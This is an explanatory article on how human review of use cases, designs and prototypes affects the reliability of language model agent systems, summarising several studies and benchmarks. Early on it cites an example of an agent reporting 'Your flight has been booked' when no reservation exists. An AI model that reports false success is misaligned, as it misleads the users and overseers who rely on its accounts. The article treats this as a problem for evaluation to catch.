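# Human review in the design and testing of language model agent systems, and its effect on reliability

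## What does human review mean when an agent system is designed and tested?

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday for less than 200 euros. The agent queries an airline's search service, reads the results, drops the flights that cost too much, fills in the passenger's details and sends the order. The agent system consists of the model, its written instructions (the prompt), the search and payment tools, a memory of earlier steps and, where several agents share the job, rules for passing work between them. A fault in any of these parts can spoil the booking.

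Every run produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent did and observed. According to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, a trajectory usually contains the initial instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A trajectory can look fine even when the result is wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, notes that an agent may end its run with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. A reviewer has to decide whether to read the record, check the database, or do both.

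Human review means that a person examines an intermediate or final product and can change it, reject it or send it back. A manager who receives a copy of the plan but cannot alter it is not reviewing it. In a fully automated pipeline, nobody intervenes between the initial request and the finished product. In hybrid mode, people guide the first part of the work and automation completes the rest.

### Two settings with one vocabulary

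"Human review" covers two different jobs. In the first, agents write software that a user has asked for, and the user inspects their work along the way. In AISD, a system from *Experimenting a New Programming Practice with LLMs* (2024), the user reviews the use cases, may revise the design and then tries the prototype. In the second job, the agent is itself the product, and its future users try it out while the developers can still change it. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), for example, researchers built a prototype coding assistant that offers unprompted suggestions, studied how seven professional developers worked with it, and then refined it.

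Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, survey 355 papers on the engineering of agents and exclude work in which agents merely write or repair other software. The two are harder to separate in practice. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering, and 18 of them used such agents in their own daily work. The same person may review code that an agent wrote and test an agent that writes code on the same day.

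The distinction between reviewing an ordinary program and reviewing an agent still matters when weighing evidence. An ordinary program, once built, mostly behaves the same way each time, so its reviewer mainly has to check whether it does what the user wanted. An agent can handle a request well once and badly the next time. A finding about review in one setting therefore doesn't apply to the other without further argument.

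### What a person examines at each stage

Human review can begin before anything runs, with a list of use cases. A use case is a short statement of something a user must be able to do with the system, such as "a traveller can change the date of a booking without paying twice". The reviewer checks whether the list is complete, whether each item is right, and whether any item is unwanted. Ge and colleagues describe a project in which researchers interviewed six employees about a planned chatbot for personnel questions. The employees worried about unreliable answers, so the researchers required the chatbot to give citations that a reader could verify and to decline to answer when it lacked supporting information.

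Next comes the system design, which specifies the agents, the tools each may call, the information that passes between them and when the system must stop and ask. A reviewer might notice that the booking agent can charge a card but has no tool for checking whether the reservation went through. Spotting such a gap takes more expertise than reading use cases, and many ordinary users do not have it.

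A prototype is an early working version of the system, built to be tried and changed. It lets people use the agent instead of reading about it, and they find problems that nobody had thought to cover in the written use cases. For example, the agent might ask for the passport number twice, or offer a cheap flight with a nine-hour stop in the middle of the night.

Developers test the system on a fixed set of tasks and report its pass rate, the share of required use cases or tests that it satisfies. Much of this work can be automated. Program code can check whether the reservation exists. A language model can act as a simulated user, playing the traveller in the conversation. A language model can also act as a model judge, which grades another system's output or trajectory, for example on whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly. Anthropic describes model judges as flexible and easy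 to scale but inconsistent from one grading to the next, and advises developers to calibrate them against human experts, whose grading is slow and expensive.

People at this stage also review the tests. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher examined the failures and found, among other faults, a grader that rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the test was repaired and the model was given a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. An automated pipeline that accepted the first score would have looked for faults in the wrong place.

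At release, reviewers decide whether the system should go out, to whom, and with which known failures. Some teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) give an agent to their own employees first, because errors do less harm internally and colleagues can monitor the agent. Lyu and colleagues also found closed trial releases and A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results.

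Research covers these stages very unevenly. Of the 355 papers in the survey by Ge and colleagues, 215 contribute to testing and 127 to architecture and design, but only 26 to requirements, where use cases belong (a paper can count in more than one category). People also seem to have a larger role in practice than in published designs. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports human user feedback as a design pattern in just 5 of 106 papers, most of them from before the end of 2024. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The two figures measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it does mean that there is little literature on a common practice.

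### Review of a design and approval of an action

Reviewing an agent's design differs from approving one of its actions while it is in use. A booking agent may wait for the traveller's approval before it charges a card, and the answer affects only that payment. If a reviewer changes the design so that the agent always shows the full price, including baggage, the change affects every later run.

Deciding which actions need human approval is part of designing the system. Ge and colleagues describe an agent for bonus payments that asks for the amount if the request omits it, and refers the request to a person if it cannot determine who authorised the payment. The people who deploy the system write these rules, and reviewers can check them like any other part of the design.

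Human approval during use also changes how good an agent has to be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who checks each output acts as a backstop, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Evidence about approvals can show how well people spot an agent's errors, but it cannot by itself show whether reviewing a plan or a prototype leads to a better system.

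### What software development already assumed about early feedback

The case for showing people unfinished work is much older than language models. In the waterfall model, developers go through requirements, design, implementation and testing in sequence, which becomes costly when requirements change or feedback arrives late. Lyu and colleagues recount that the later spiral model and V-model introduced iteration and earlier checks, and that agile methods then favoured frequent delivery and close work with the customer. These changes assume that people often cannot state what they need until they have something to react to, and that a misunderstanding costs more to fix once other work depends on it. Agents challenge the second assumption but not the first. One practitioner in the interviews reported that product managers now build a demonstration before writing any requirements, because it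 costs so little. If agents can rebuild a whole program cheaply, correcting it late may cost less than it used to. Somebody still has to notice the error, though, and the interviewees said that their effort had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

### Kinds of feedback

A reviewer's reaction can take several forms. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, distinguish four.

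Evaluative feedback is a judgement of quality, such as two stars out of five for a booking, or a preference for one of two itineraries. People give it quickly and in large amounts, and developers can use it to choose between two designs, but a two-star rating does not show what went wrong. Corrective feedback changes the output directly, as when the traveller replaces the 6 a.m. flight with the one at noon. It contains far more information than evaluative feedback but takes the user more effort. Guidance consists of instructions, critiques or demonstrations that shape what the agent does, such as "never book a connection shorter than an hour". Implicit feedback is whatever developers or the agent can infer from users' behaviour. It takes no extra effort from the user, but its meaning is uncertain. If travellers keep opening the airline's own website after the agent has answered, they may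 distrust the agent's prices, or they may only want to choose a seat.

Feedback also varies in granularity. A single verdict on a whole trajectory is easy to give, but if the agent took thirty steps, it does not show which of them caused the problem. Comments on particular steps do show this, but the reviewer has more work to do because they have to read the steps.

People can give feedback before, during or after a task. Feedback beforehand can prevent serious mistakes, but it takes effort from users before they have seen any of the agent's work. Feedback during the task lets the agent change course, provided that the system alerts the person in time. Feedback afterwards interrupts nobody, but it comes too late to guide the agent on that task, such as a booking.

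Zou and colleagues drew up these categories for people working alongside agents. The categories also fit design review if we add a step in which a developer uses the person's correction to change a prompt, tool or test. Without that step, a traveller who corrects a flight time fixes one booking but doesn't improve the design.

### Usability and reliability as things one can measure

Claims that review "improves" a system need a measure of improvement. The International Organization for Standardization's standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users, in a particular context, can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. For the booking agent, effectiveness is how accurately and completely travellers get the trip they wanted. Efficiency compares that result with the time, effort and money they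 spent, and satisfaction covers their physical, cognitive and emotional responses. Because the standard treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, it can't be determined from the code alone, and an agent that suits a frequent flyer at a desk may not work for a first-time passenger with a phone.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should over repeated runs and varied inputs. Rabanser and colleagues break it into four parts: consistency when nothing changes, robustness when the wording or surroundings change, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on the harm when it fails). Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability, so it equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or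 always fails, and 0 when half the runs succeed.

An average success rate hides much of this. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that two in a row succeed is p × p, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Evaluators write this measure as pass^k. It falls quickly:

| Success per run | All 3 runs succeed | All 8 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 92% |
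| 90% | 73% | 43% |
| 70% | 34% | 6% |

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it rises with k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with 70% success. Over three attempts, pass@3 is about 97%, while the chance that all three succeed is 34.3%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who will pick the best of three drafts, but when three travellers each need a ticket, the chance that all three runs succeed is the more useful measure.

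The p in the formula is the chance of success on a single task, so an average over many tasks cannot replace it. For example, two agents might both average 90% over ten tasks, one by always completing the same nine and the other by having a 90% chance of success on each. If each task is run eight times, the first agent will succeed in all eight runs on nine tasks, while the second can expect to do so on only about four. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases by sorting tasks into those that an agent solves in all runs, in some, or in none. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together. It is therefore safer to repeat the runs and count the successes than to rely on the formula.

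*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises related work for reporting only the success rate on a first attempt, often from a single run. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, although accuracy had risen considerably. They used two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, so results might differ for other tasks or set-ups.

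The same arithmetic applies when a person tries out a prototype. If the rebooking agent succeeds 70% of the time and a reviewer tries it three times, the reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

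## What happens when users review use cases, design and prototype in turn?

AISD (AI-aided Software Development), the system mentioned earlier that lets users review use cases, design and prototype, turns a request of a sentence or so into a small Python program with a graphical interface. Simiao Zhang and colleagues described it in January 2024 in *Experimenting a New Programming Practice with LLMs*, and they also measured how well it worked without the user. It ran on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, so the exact figures are out of date. Comparing a system with and without its user is still unusual. According to *AgentForge* (2026), which presents a platform for teaching people to work with software agents, most multi-agent systems are designed mainly for automation or benchmark scores, with little attention to human participation.

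### From a request to a prototype

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for a neural network classifier that identifies the species of an iris from measurements of the flower. AISD sends this request to the language model and instructs it to act as a product manager and write use cases. The model drafts four use cases: the user can enter the measurements, submit them to the classifier, obtain the result, and view it in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The user wants to see the result in the program's window instead, so they change the last use case to show it "on a board" and leave the other three unchanged.

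Zhang and colleagues thought that writing a full list from scratch would burden users and that relying on an unchecked list would be risky, so they had users correct a draft. They also kept the list short, reasoning that people and language models both have limited attention spans. *iReDev* (2025), a later framework for writing requirements, also pauses for a person to confirm each important document its agents hand over.

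Once the user accepts the use cases, the model acts as a software architect and writes a single design document. It lists at most six source files, with about a line on what each one does. The iris tool had four: a main file and one each for the classification algorithm, the graphical interface and utility functions. The user can revise this list or leave it as it is. An ordinary user would probably find little to object to in the iris design, because it doesn't cover which measurements the user will enter or how the tool will present the answer.

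*A Viable Paradigm of Software Automation* (2025) proposes AutoSW, a system that gives people a different job at the design stage. They describe the physical constraints that the software will face in the real world. They can do this without professional knowledge of development, whereas people who don't program would understand little from a list of source files.

AISD then has the model write all the files in one session, since files written separately may not fit together. Another pass checks for empty functions and missing imports. AISD then automatically runs unit tests on single functions and a start-up test to check whether the program runs at all. If a test fails, the model receives the code and the error message and tries again, up to a set limit. In the Airplane War Game task, for example, the program crashed at the start because one function called another without a required argument.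 The error message gave the file and line, so the model could attempt a repair without human help.

The first prototype of the iris tool ran, but it had a single input box with no hint about what to type, and it displayed the species as a number. It literally satisfied the use cases, since the user could enter characteristics and view a result. Only a person looking at the screen would notice that it was close to useless. The user revised the use cases again, naming the four measurements (the length and width of the sepals and of the petals) and requiring the name of the species. AISD went back to the design stage and built a new version, which met the user's expectations.

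If manual testing in AISD produces an error message, the user passes it to the model, which repairs the code. If the program runs but does the wrong thing, the user rewrites the use case and AISD starts again from the design. The user can also add overlooked use cases. The experiment allowed up to five rounds of testing and revision.

### Seventy-two small programs

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues assembled a benchmark called CAASD (Capability Assessment of Automatic Software Development). Its 72 tasks, which include small games and personal websites, take about 240 lines of code on average. Each task has a short, often vague request and a list of reference use cases, but the development systems receive only the request. The researchers ran each finished program and checked each reference use case by hand to calculate the program's pass rate.

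They compared AISD with two fully automated pipelines, running all three on GPT-3.5. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides development into design, coding and testing, and splits these phases into subtasks. Two agents work on each subtask. One gives instructions, the other proposes solutions, and they talk until they agree. The agent proposing solutions can first ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library it needs. A programmer might ask a client such questions, but here they go to another agent, which has no information about the user's wishes beyond the original request.

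*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models its pipeline on a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The agents exchange documents in fixed formats instead of chatting, because information can get distorted over several rounds of conversation. The engineer agent runs its own code and tries up to three times to fix it.

The results were as follows. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

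| System | Human review | Average pass rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISD | Use cases and prototype | 75.2% | 21,993 |
| AISD without people | None | 24.1% | not given |
| ChatDev | None | 32.2% | 28,734 |
| MetaGPT | None | 12.5% | 37,136 |

Without people, AISD did worse than ChatDev, so its lead over ChatDev cannot come from better automation. This is stronger evidence for the human contribution than the comparison between complete systems alone. The averages also don't show how often AISD failed completely. It satisfied none of the reference use cases in about 34 of the 72 tasks without people, compared with only four with them.

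AISD also used the fewest tokens, but token counts leave out the user's time. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many minutes people spent reading use cases or trying prototypes, so the experiment does not show how much of their time the extra 51 points took.

MetaGPT's low score should be interpreted with some caution. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to MetaGPT's long requirements documents, which include competitor analyses and charts and may have overwhelmed the model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by shortening the documents. Hong and colleagues obtained their best coding scores with GPT-4, a stronger model that may have handled long inputs better.

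The two older systems had also been compared with each other, with opposite results. Qian and colleagues found that human judges preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88% of cases, while Hong and colleagues ranked MetaGPT above ChatDev on seven tasks. Qian and colleagues measured whether the code was free of placeholders, whether it ran, and how similar in meaning it was to the request, using a numerical score. Hong and colleagues graded how well the code ran and counted the small repairs people had to make by hand, such as correcting a class name. Neither team checked programs against a list of use cases, as CAASD does, so CAASD comes closer to measuring what a user cares about. Still, each of these teams designed a test that its own system won, and in AISD's case the same researchers built the system, wrote the benchmark and graded the programs.

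### How often people stepped in

Zhang and colleagues counted the revisions made before each task reached its final score. They counted all changes to the use cases before coding as one revision, and each later use case rewrite or repair request in a round of manual testing as another.

| Use cases revised before coding? | Revisions after trying the prototype | Tasks | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
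| No | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| No | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Yes | 0 | 14 | 68.6% |
| Yes | 1 | 8 | 81.4% |
| Yes | 2 | 12 | 85.4% |
| Yes | 3 | 11 | 86.7% |
| Yes | 4 | 9 | 86.9% |
| Yes | 5 | 16 | 52.6% |

People corrected the drafted use cases in 70 of the 72 tasks. Only one task reached its final score with no revision of any kind. The average of 3.5 revisions per task understates the work, because the user has to try the program against every use case to find out whether a revision is necessary, and the count excludes rounds of checking that found nothing to revise. The count also gives the same weight to a changed word and a rewritten list, so it does not measure how bad the 70 drafts were.

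The 16 tasks in the bottom row, which had the most revisions, had the lowest average, more likely because difficult tasks need more revisions than because too much reviewing does harm. Users stop when a program does everything they want, so the tasks that use up all five rounds are mostly the ones that GPT-3.5 could not manage. For example, one task asked for a voice assistant that understands speech and answers, but after several rounds of prompting, the program could still only record the user's voice.

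Zhang and colleagues also followed the same tasks from round to round to see whether revisions helped. The median pass rate rose gradually, reaching 100% after more than three revisions, though some tasks stayed at zero throughout. The 14 tasks in the third row failed almost a third of their use cases on average, yet they have no later revision, presumably because further rounds brought no improvement or the reviewers could not think of a better wording. Zhang and colleagues advise users to continue until they struggle to improve the use cases and the program reports no more errors.

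### What the 51 points are made of

For the run without people, Zhang and colleagues removed both the correction of use cases and the manual testing. The 51-point difference is therefore the joint effect of two kinds of review, and the table of revisions is not detailed enough to separate them. Fifteen tasks reached their final score with the first prototype, before any feedback from manual testing, and they account for about 15 points of the 75.2% average. The first prototypes in the other 57 tasks may have scored anything from zero to just below their final result, so in principle correcting the use cases could have produced almost all of the gain or very little of it. Two more runs, one with only the use cases reviewed and one with only the prototype tested, would have shown the effect of each kind of review on its own.

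Design review was optional in AISD, and the revision counts do not cover it, so AISD provides no evidence for or against showing users a design.

Zhang and colleagues counted two kinds of contribution from manual testing as one. Rewriting a use case because the program displays a number instead of a name requires knowing what the user expected, but copying an error message into the system does not. If many of the revisions after the first prototype were of the second kind, a better automatic tester could have supplied them, and the experiment credits people with work that software could do.

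Luck is a smaller concern. A language model produces a different program each time, so a user who goes through five rounds also gets several chances at a good one. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the version without people five times per task and kept the best score. These scores averaged only 24.1%, so extra attempts alone can hardly explain the gap.

However, the scores with people are also for the best version produced in any round. Picking that version requires the list of reference use cases, which nobody has in ordinary use. A user who kept the last version might have a worse program, because a new build can break something that worked before. Like pass@k, a best-of-several score does not measure reliability. The experiment also did not measure users' effort or satisfaction.

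### Who played the user?

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many reviewers took part, what programming experience they had or how they were connected to the project. In the iris example they write that "we" revised the use cases, which suggests that the researchers themselves played the user, at least there.

This matters because the researchers had the reference use cases. Suppose the reference list for a game includes a pause button. A reviewer who knows the list will notice that the draft lacks one and add it, perhaps without meaning to favour AISD. ChatDev and MetaGPT had only the short request to work from. In the worst case, the 75.2% would mainly reflect GPT-3.5's ability to implement use cases that reviewers had copied from the reference list. Zhang and colleagues report no precaution against this, such as keeping the reference list from the reviewers or hiding from the graders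 which system had produced each program.

Part of this advantage is legitimate, because real users know things that their first request leaves out. No automated pipeline could have inferred from the request for an iris classifier that its user wanted the answer on a board, and getting such knowledge into the system is one of the main purposes of review. But real users have no finished list of requirements, and they discover some of them only when the prototype turns out wrong. The experiment therefore probably overstates what real users would achieve in five rounds, though we can't estimate by how much.

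The result might have been just as good if the user had written out every requirement at the start and then let AISD run without interruption. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Similar tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the AISD experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The 51-point gap was measured with GPT-3.5, and there is no good reason to expect the same gap with a current model.

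*AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) is the closest successor to AISD in design. The person who commissions an application confirms its requirements, gives feedback on successive versions and makes the final decision to release it. When the application changes, that person's earlier approval and the results of earlier checks lapse, because they applied to the previous version. To keep the agents' guesses from turning into requirements, the system splits the requirements into separate constraints and ties each one to a word-for-word excerpt from the application's stated purpose. These are sensible answers to problems that AISD left open, but He and colleagues report no experiment, so whether they lead to better software is unknown.

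Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Asuka-Bench*, ran a comparable experiment without human reviewers. They started from detailed requirements for 50 web applications and reduced each set to a vague request. One request was for a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. Its hidden requirements included preventing customers from ordering out-of-stock products. A coding agent built the site from the request alone. Another agent then tested the site in a browser against prepared test cases, and a language model turned the failures into written feedback. The coding agent had three rounds, including the first build.

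In the best set-up, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the pass rate, which gives more weight to difficult items, rose from 56.6% in the first round to 82.1% in the second and 90.1% in the third. The benchmark differs from CAASD, so these scores are not directly comparable with AISD's. GPT-5.4 satisfied more than half of the hidden requirements at the first attempt, which left less for a reviewer to add than with GPT-3.5, but feedback still raised the pass rate by 33.5 percentage points.

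Wang and colleagues also tried the alternative that was missing from the AISD experiment. They gave six models the full requirements at the start, with a single round and no feedback. The figures for four of them, all using the coding tool Claude Code, are these:

| Model | Vague request, first round | Vague request, third round | Full requirements, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7% | 89.4% | 68.1% |
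| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.8% | 76.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.3% | 70.1% | 54.8% |

Giving the models full requirements in advance raised their scores by 9 to 18 points across the six models, but all six scored higher still after three rounds that began with a vague request. This supports AISD's premise that it helps to look at a prototype and respond. It does not show that feedback can replace a good specification, because the models had only one attempt with the full requirements and three with the vague request. Wang and colleagues did not test full requirements with three rounds, which might well have scored higher than either approach.

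What was suspected of AISD's reviewers is openly part of this benchmark's design. The simulated user's feedback comes straight from the results on the reference test cases, so the coding agent gradually learns what the tests require. A real person would overlook some failures and describe others badly. The 90.1% is therefore closer to what a model can achieve with an exceptionally thorough and well-informed reviewer than with an ordinary one.

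After three rounds, the best configuration had an average pass rate of about 90%, but only 52% of its applications passed every item. An application has almost 16 items on average, and a single failure makes it incomplete. Most of the remaining faults were in how features behave and how the site handles unusual input, while missing buttons and panels were rarer. A person who clicks through a prototype for a few minutes will probably notice a missing button, but may never try to order more of a product than is in stock.

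The order of the feedback also affected repairs. When a basic feature failed, the browser agent skipped the tests that depended on it, and the coding agent received a report of only the underlying fault. In the four models that Wang and colleagues compared, this led to more successful repairs than feedback on every failed test. GLM-5, for example, repaired 61.8% of the reported failures in the second round, compared with 45.9% when it received the complete list. Reviewers may also make repairs harder by reporting every problem at once.

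These results don't rule out that a reviewer contributes only information, which a second model could pass on just as well. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, tested this by showing people and models the same picture of an animal. "Vibe coding" means programming by describing the desired result in ordinary language instead of writing code. GPT-5 wrote code to reproduce the picture. In each of 15 rounds, a selector chose the better of the last two drawings, and an instructor wrote what to change next. People filled both roles in one condition, and GPT-5 filled both in the other. Separate groups of people then rated how closely the drawings resembled the picture.

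The two conditions started at the same level, but over the rounds the drawings that people guided improved and those that GPT-5 guided got worse. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words and described the animal in detail, while people wrote about 18 words on what needed changing. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not help. When Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro took over both roles, the drawings did not improve over the rounds, though Claude came closer to the human result.

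Hu and colleagues also separated choosing between versions from writing instructions, which AISD's users did together when they judged a prototype and then wrote a correction. When people wrote the instructions, whether a person or GPT-5 chose between the drawings made no significant difference (average ratings in the last rounds were about 2.7 and 2.9). When GPT-5 wrote the instructions, having a person choose raised the rating from about 1.7 to 2.3, still well below the level reached when people wrote them. If the same holds for ordinary software, a reviewer's time is better spent on wording the correction than on choosing between versions. That is far from certain, because the drawings only had to look right to people and had no hidden behaviour for a reviewer to miss.

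## How can people correct requirements and plans before agents build?

Users of AISD corrected the drafted use cases before any code existed, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of that step on its own. The argument for correcting use cases early is that later work copies earlier mistakes. Suppose the request for a flight-booking agent mentions cancellations, and a model expands this into "travellers can cancel free of charge within 24 hours". One agent adds a refund tool to the design, another writes the code that calls it, and a third writes a test to check that a cancellation after 23 hours returns the full price. The test passes, although the airline never offered free cancellation. Later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because they all use the requirement as the standard of correctness. Someone who knows the airline's rules could have fixed it at the start by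 deleting one line.

### Review when agents hand over their work

*iReDev*, the framework that pauses for a person to confirm important documents, divides the writing of requirements among six agents. It can start from a request as short as "I need a shopping website." An interviewer agent questions an end-user agent about goals and frustrations, and a deployer agent about servers and security. The end-user and deployer agents are language models playing the part of people. The interviewer uses their answers to list the user requirements and operating conditions. An analyst agent turns the two lists into system requirements and a model of them, such as a use case diagram, which shows who uses the system and for what. An archivist agent then writes the full specification, and a reviewer agent checks it for ambiguity, contradictions and repetition.

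People review the list of user requirements, the requirements model and the specification when each is ready. Clients check whether the list captures what they expected and confirm the parts of the specification that concern the business, such as its purpose. Requirements engineers, who turn wishes into something programmers can build, check all three documents. A client can tell at once that a requirement for free cancellation is wrong, but may not notice a missing link between two functions in a diagram.

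Corrections go into a shared store that holds every document. The client has to make each correction only once, because the store notifies each agent of changes to the documents it depends on. For example, if the client deletes free cancellation from the list, the analyst agent can revise the system requirements, which prompts the archivist to update the specification.

One weakness is that the client first sees the list after two language models have discussed it. The list may include needs that no real user has and may omit needs that didn't come up in that discussion. The client can see the invented needs on the list but has to remember the missing ones unaided.

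The evaluation compared iReDev, running on GPT-4 Turbo, with a single prompt to GPT-4 and with MetaGPT's requirements prompts on ten small systems, including a currency converter and a board game. The F1 score in the table combines how many elements of the generated diagram are correct with how many elements of a reference diagram it contains. A model judge gave the other scores.

| Measure (average over ten systems) | Single prompt | MetaGPT | iReDev |
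|---|---|---|---|
| Use case diagram, F1 (0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Specification, completeness | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Specification, correctness | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

None of these figures measures human review. The evaluation describes no human participants, and in a case study of an insurance system, the researchers say they report only fully automated collaboration and leave the variants involving people to online material. The published comparison therefore supports dividing work among agents, but it is not evidence that the pauses help.

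With an F1 of 0.39, a reviewer would probably have plenty to correct, although a diagram can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. One of the researchers wrote the references, and an outside practitioner checked them. For the requirements lists, the researchers measured only how varied the items were in meaning. The shopping website's list could therefore score higher if it included something irrelevant, such as a weather forecast, and the researchers concede that variety doesn't guarantee relevance.

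### Clarifying questions

A client who confirms a whole list has to read every line, even the correct ones. An agent that asks questions needs less of the client's attention, as long as it can tell when something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 issues (fault reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to check whether an agent's code change resolves an issue.

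The researchers had GPT-4o shorten each issue until it described the general problem without the details needed to solve it. Agents then worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the short version and no chance to ask questions, or with the short version and a user they could ask. GPT-4o, rather than a person, played this user and had the full issue, developers' comments on it and the names of the files to change. It answered only from this material, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

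Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a separate test of how often agents ask questions. Each agent received either a full or a shortened issue and could choose whether to ask. They varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened issue and none of the full ones.

| Model | Mild encouragement: asked about short / full issues | Strong encouragement: asked about short / full issues |
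|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, although it is one of the stronger coding models in the group. Llama 3.1 asked at about the same rate whether nothing or nearly everything was missing, and DeepSeek-v2 asked less when the instructions encouraged it more. Only Claude Sonnet 4 under strong encouragement came close to the ideal, and even then it asked nothing on 18% of the shortened issues. These issues had lost most of their detail, and smaller gaps are presumably harder to notice. The count excludes questions asked after each agent's first three turns. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may ask more sensibly, but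 the absence of questions from an agent is poor evidence that a request was complete.

When the researchers measured the value of the answers, they told the agent that the user had further details and instructed it to ask for them. Qwen 3 Coder often still did not ask until the researchers added a separate step in which it could write only questions.

All six models resolved significantly more issues with the answers than without them, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. The answers recovered less than 89% of the performance lost by shortening the issues, because agents could resolve some of the shortened issues without any help. Every model still did significantly better with the full issue than with questions and answers.

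Asking more questions did not reliably produce better results. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of new information. Sonnet searched the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there, such as which method failed on a certain type of input. Llama once asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the simulated user had no answer. DeepSeek-v2 asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug often doesn't know.

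These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a real user would be less helpful than the simulated one, GPT-4o. A real user might lose patience, and few clients could name the files that needed changing, as GPT-4o could. Sonnet 4 obtained file names in only 12% of issues, so they can't explain most of its gain. DeepSeek-v2 obtained them in 31%, and it resolved 13% of those issues, compared with 5% of the rest. GPT-4o also had a finished description to consult, whereas a real client may not have decided on an answer yet.

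*SWE-Clar* (2026) has 100 tasks based on commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least 4,000 dollars. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the client's initial request and recorded conversations between client and freelancer. The missing details are therefore more like those that paying clients leave out than the ones in *Ambig-SWE*, which a model removed on purpose. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of information most affect an agent's success and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

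### Planning together with the agent

In joint planning, the person sees the whole plan and can change any part of it, whereas with clarifying questions the agent decides what to discuss. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for joint planning called AMBIPOM. Its planner, a language model, breaks a task into steps and assigns them to four agents that specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. For instance, a plan to find the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces might have separate steps to identify the players, look up where they were born and compute the distance. AMBIPOM displays the steps as boxes and the flow of results between them as arrows. Each plan is a small system design, although it is for answering a question rather than producing software.

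The researchers classify the ways of changing a plan along three axes:

- **Mode** is the way a user expresses the change. In a structural change, the user edits the boxes and arrows directly. In a semantic change, the user writes a comment and the planner revises the plan.
- **Scope** is the part of the plan that the change covers. After a global comment the planner rewrites the whole plan, and after a targeted comment it rewrites only the steps that the user has selected.
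- **Level** is the size of the operation. A low-level edit adds, deletes or alters a single box or arrow, while a high-level edit merges several steps into one or splits one into several.

In AMBIPOM, a planner responding to a targeted comment receives only the selected steps. It has to keep their inputs and outputs unchanged so that the new steps fit into the rest of the plan.

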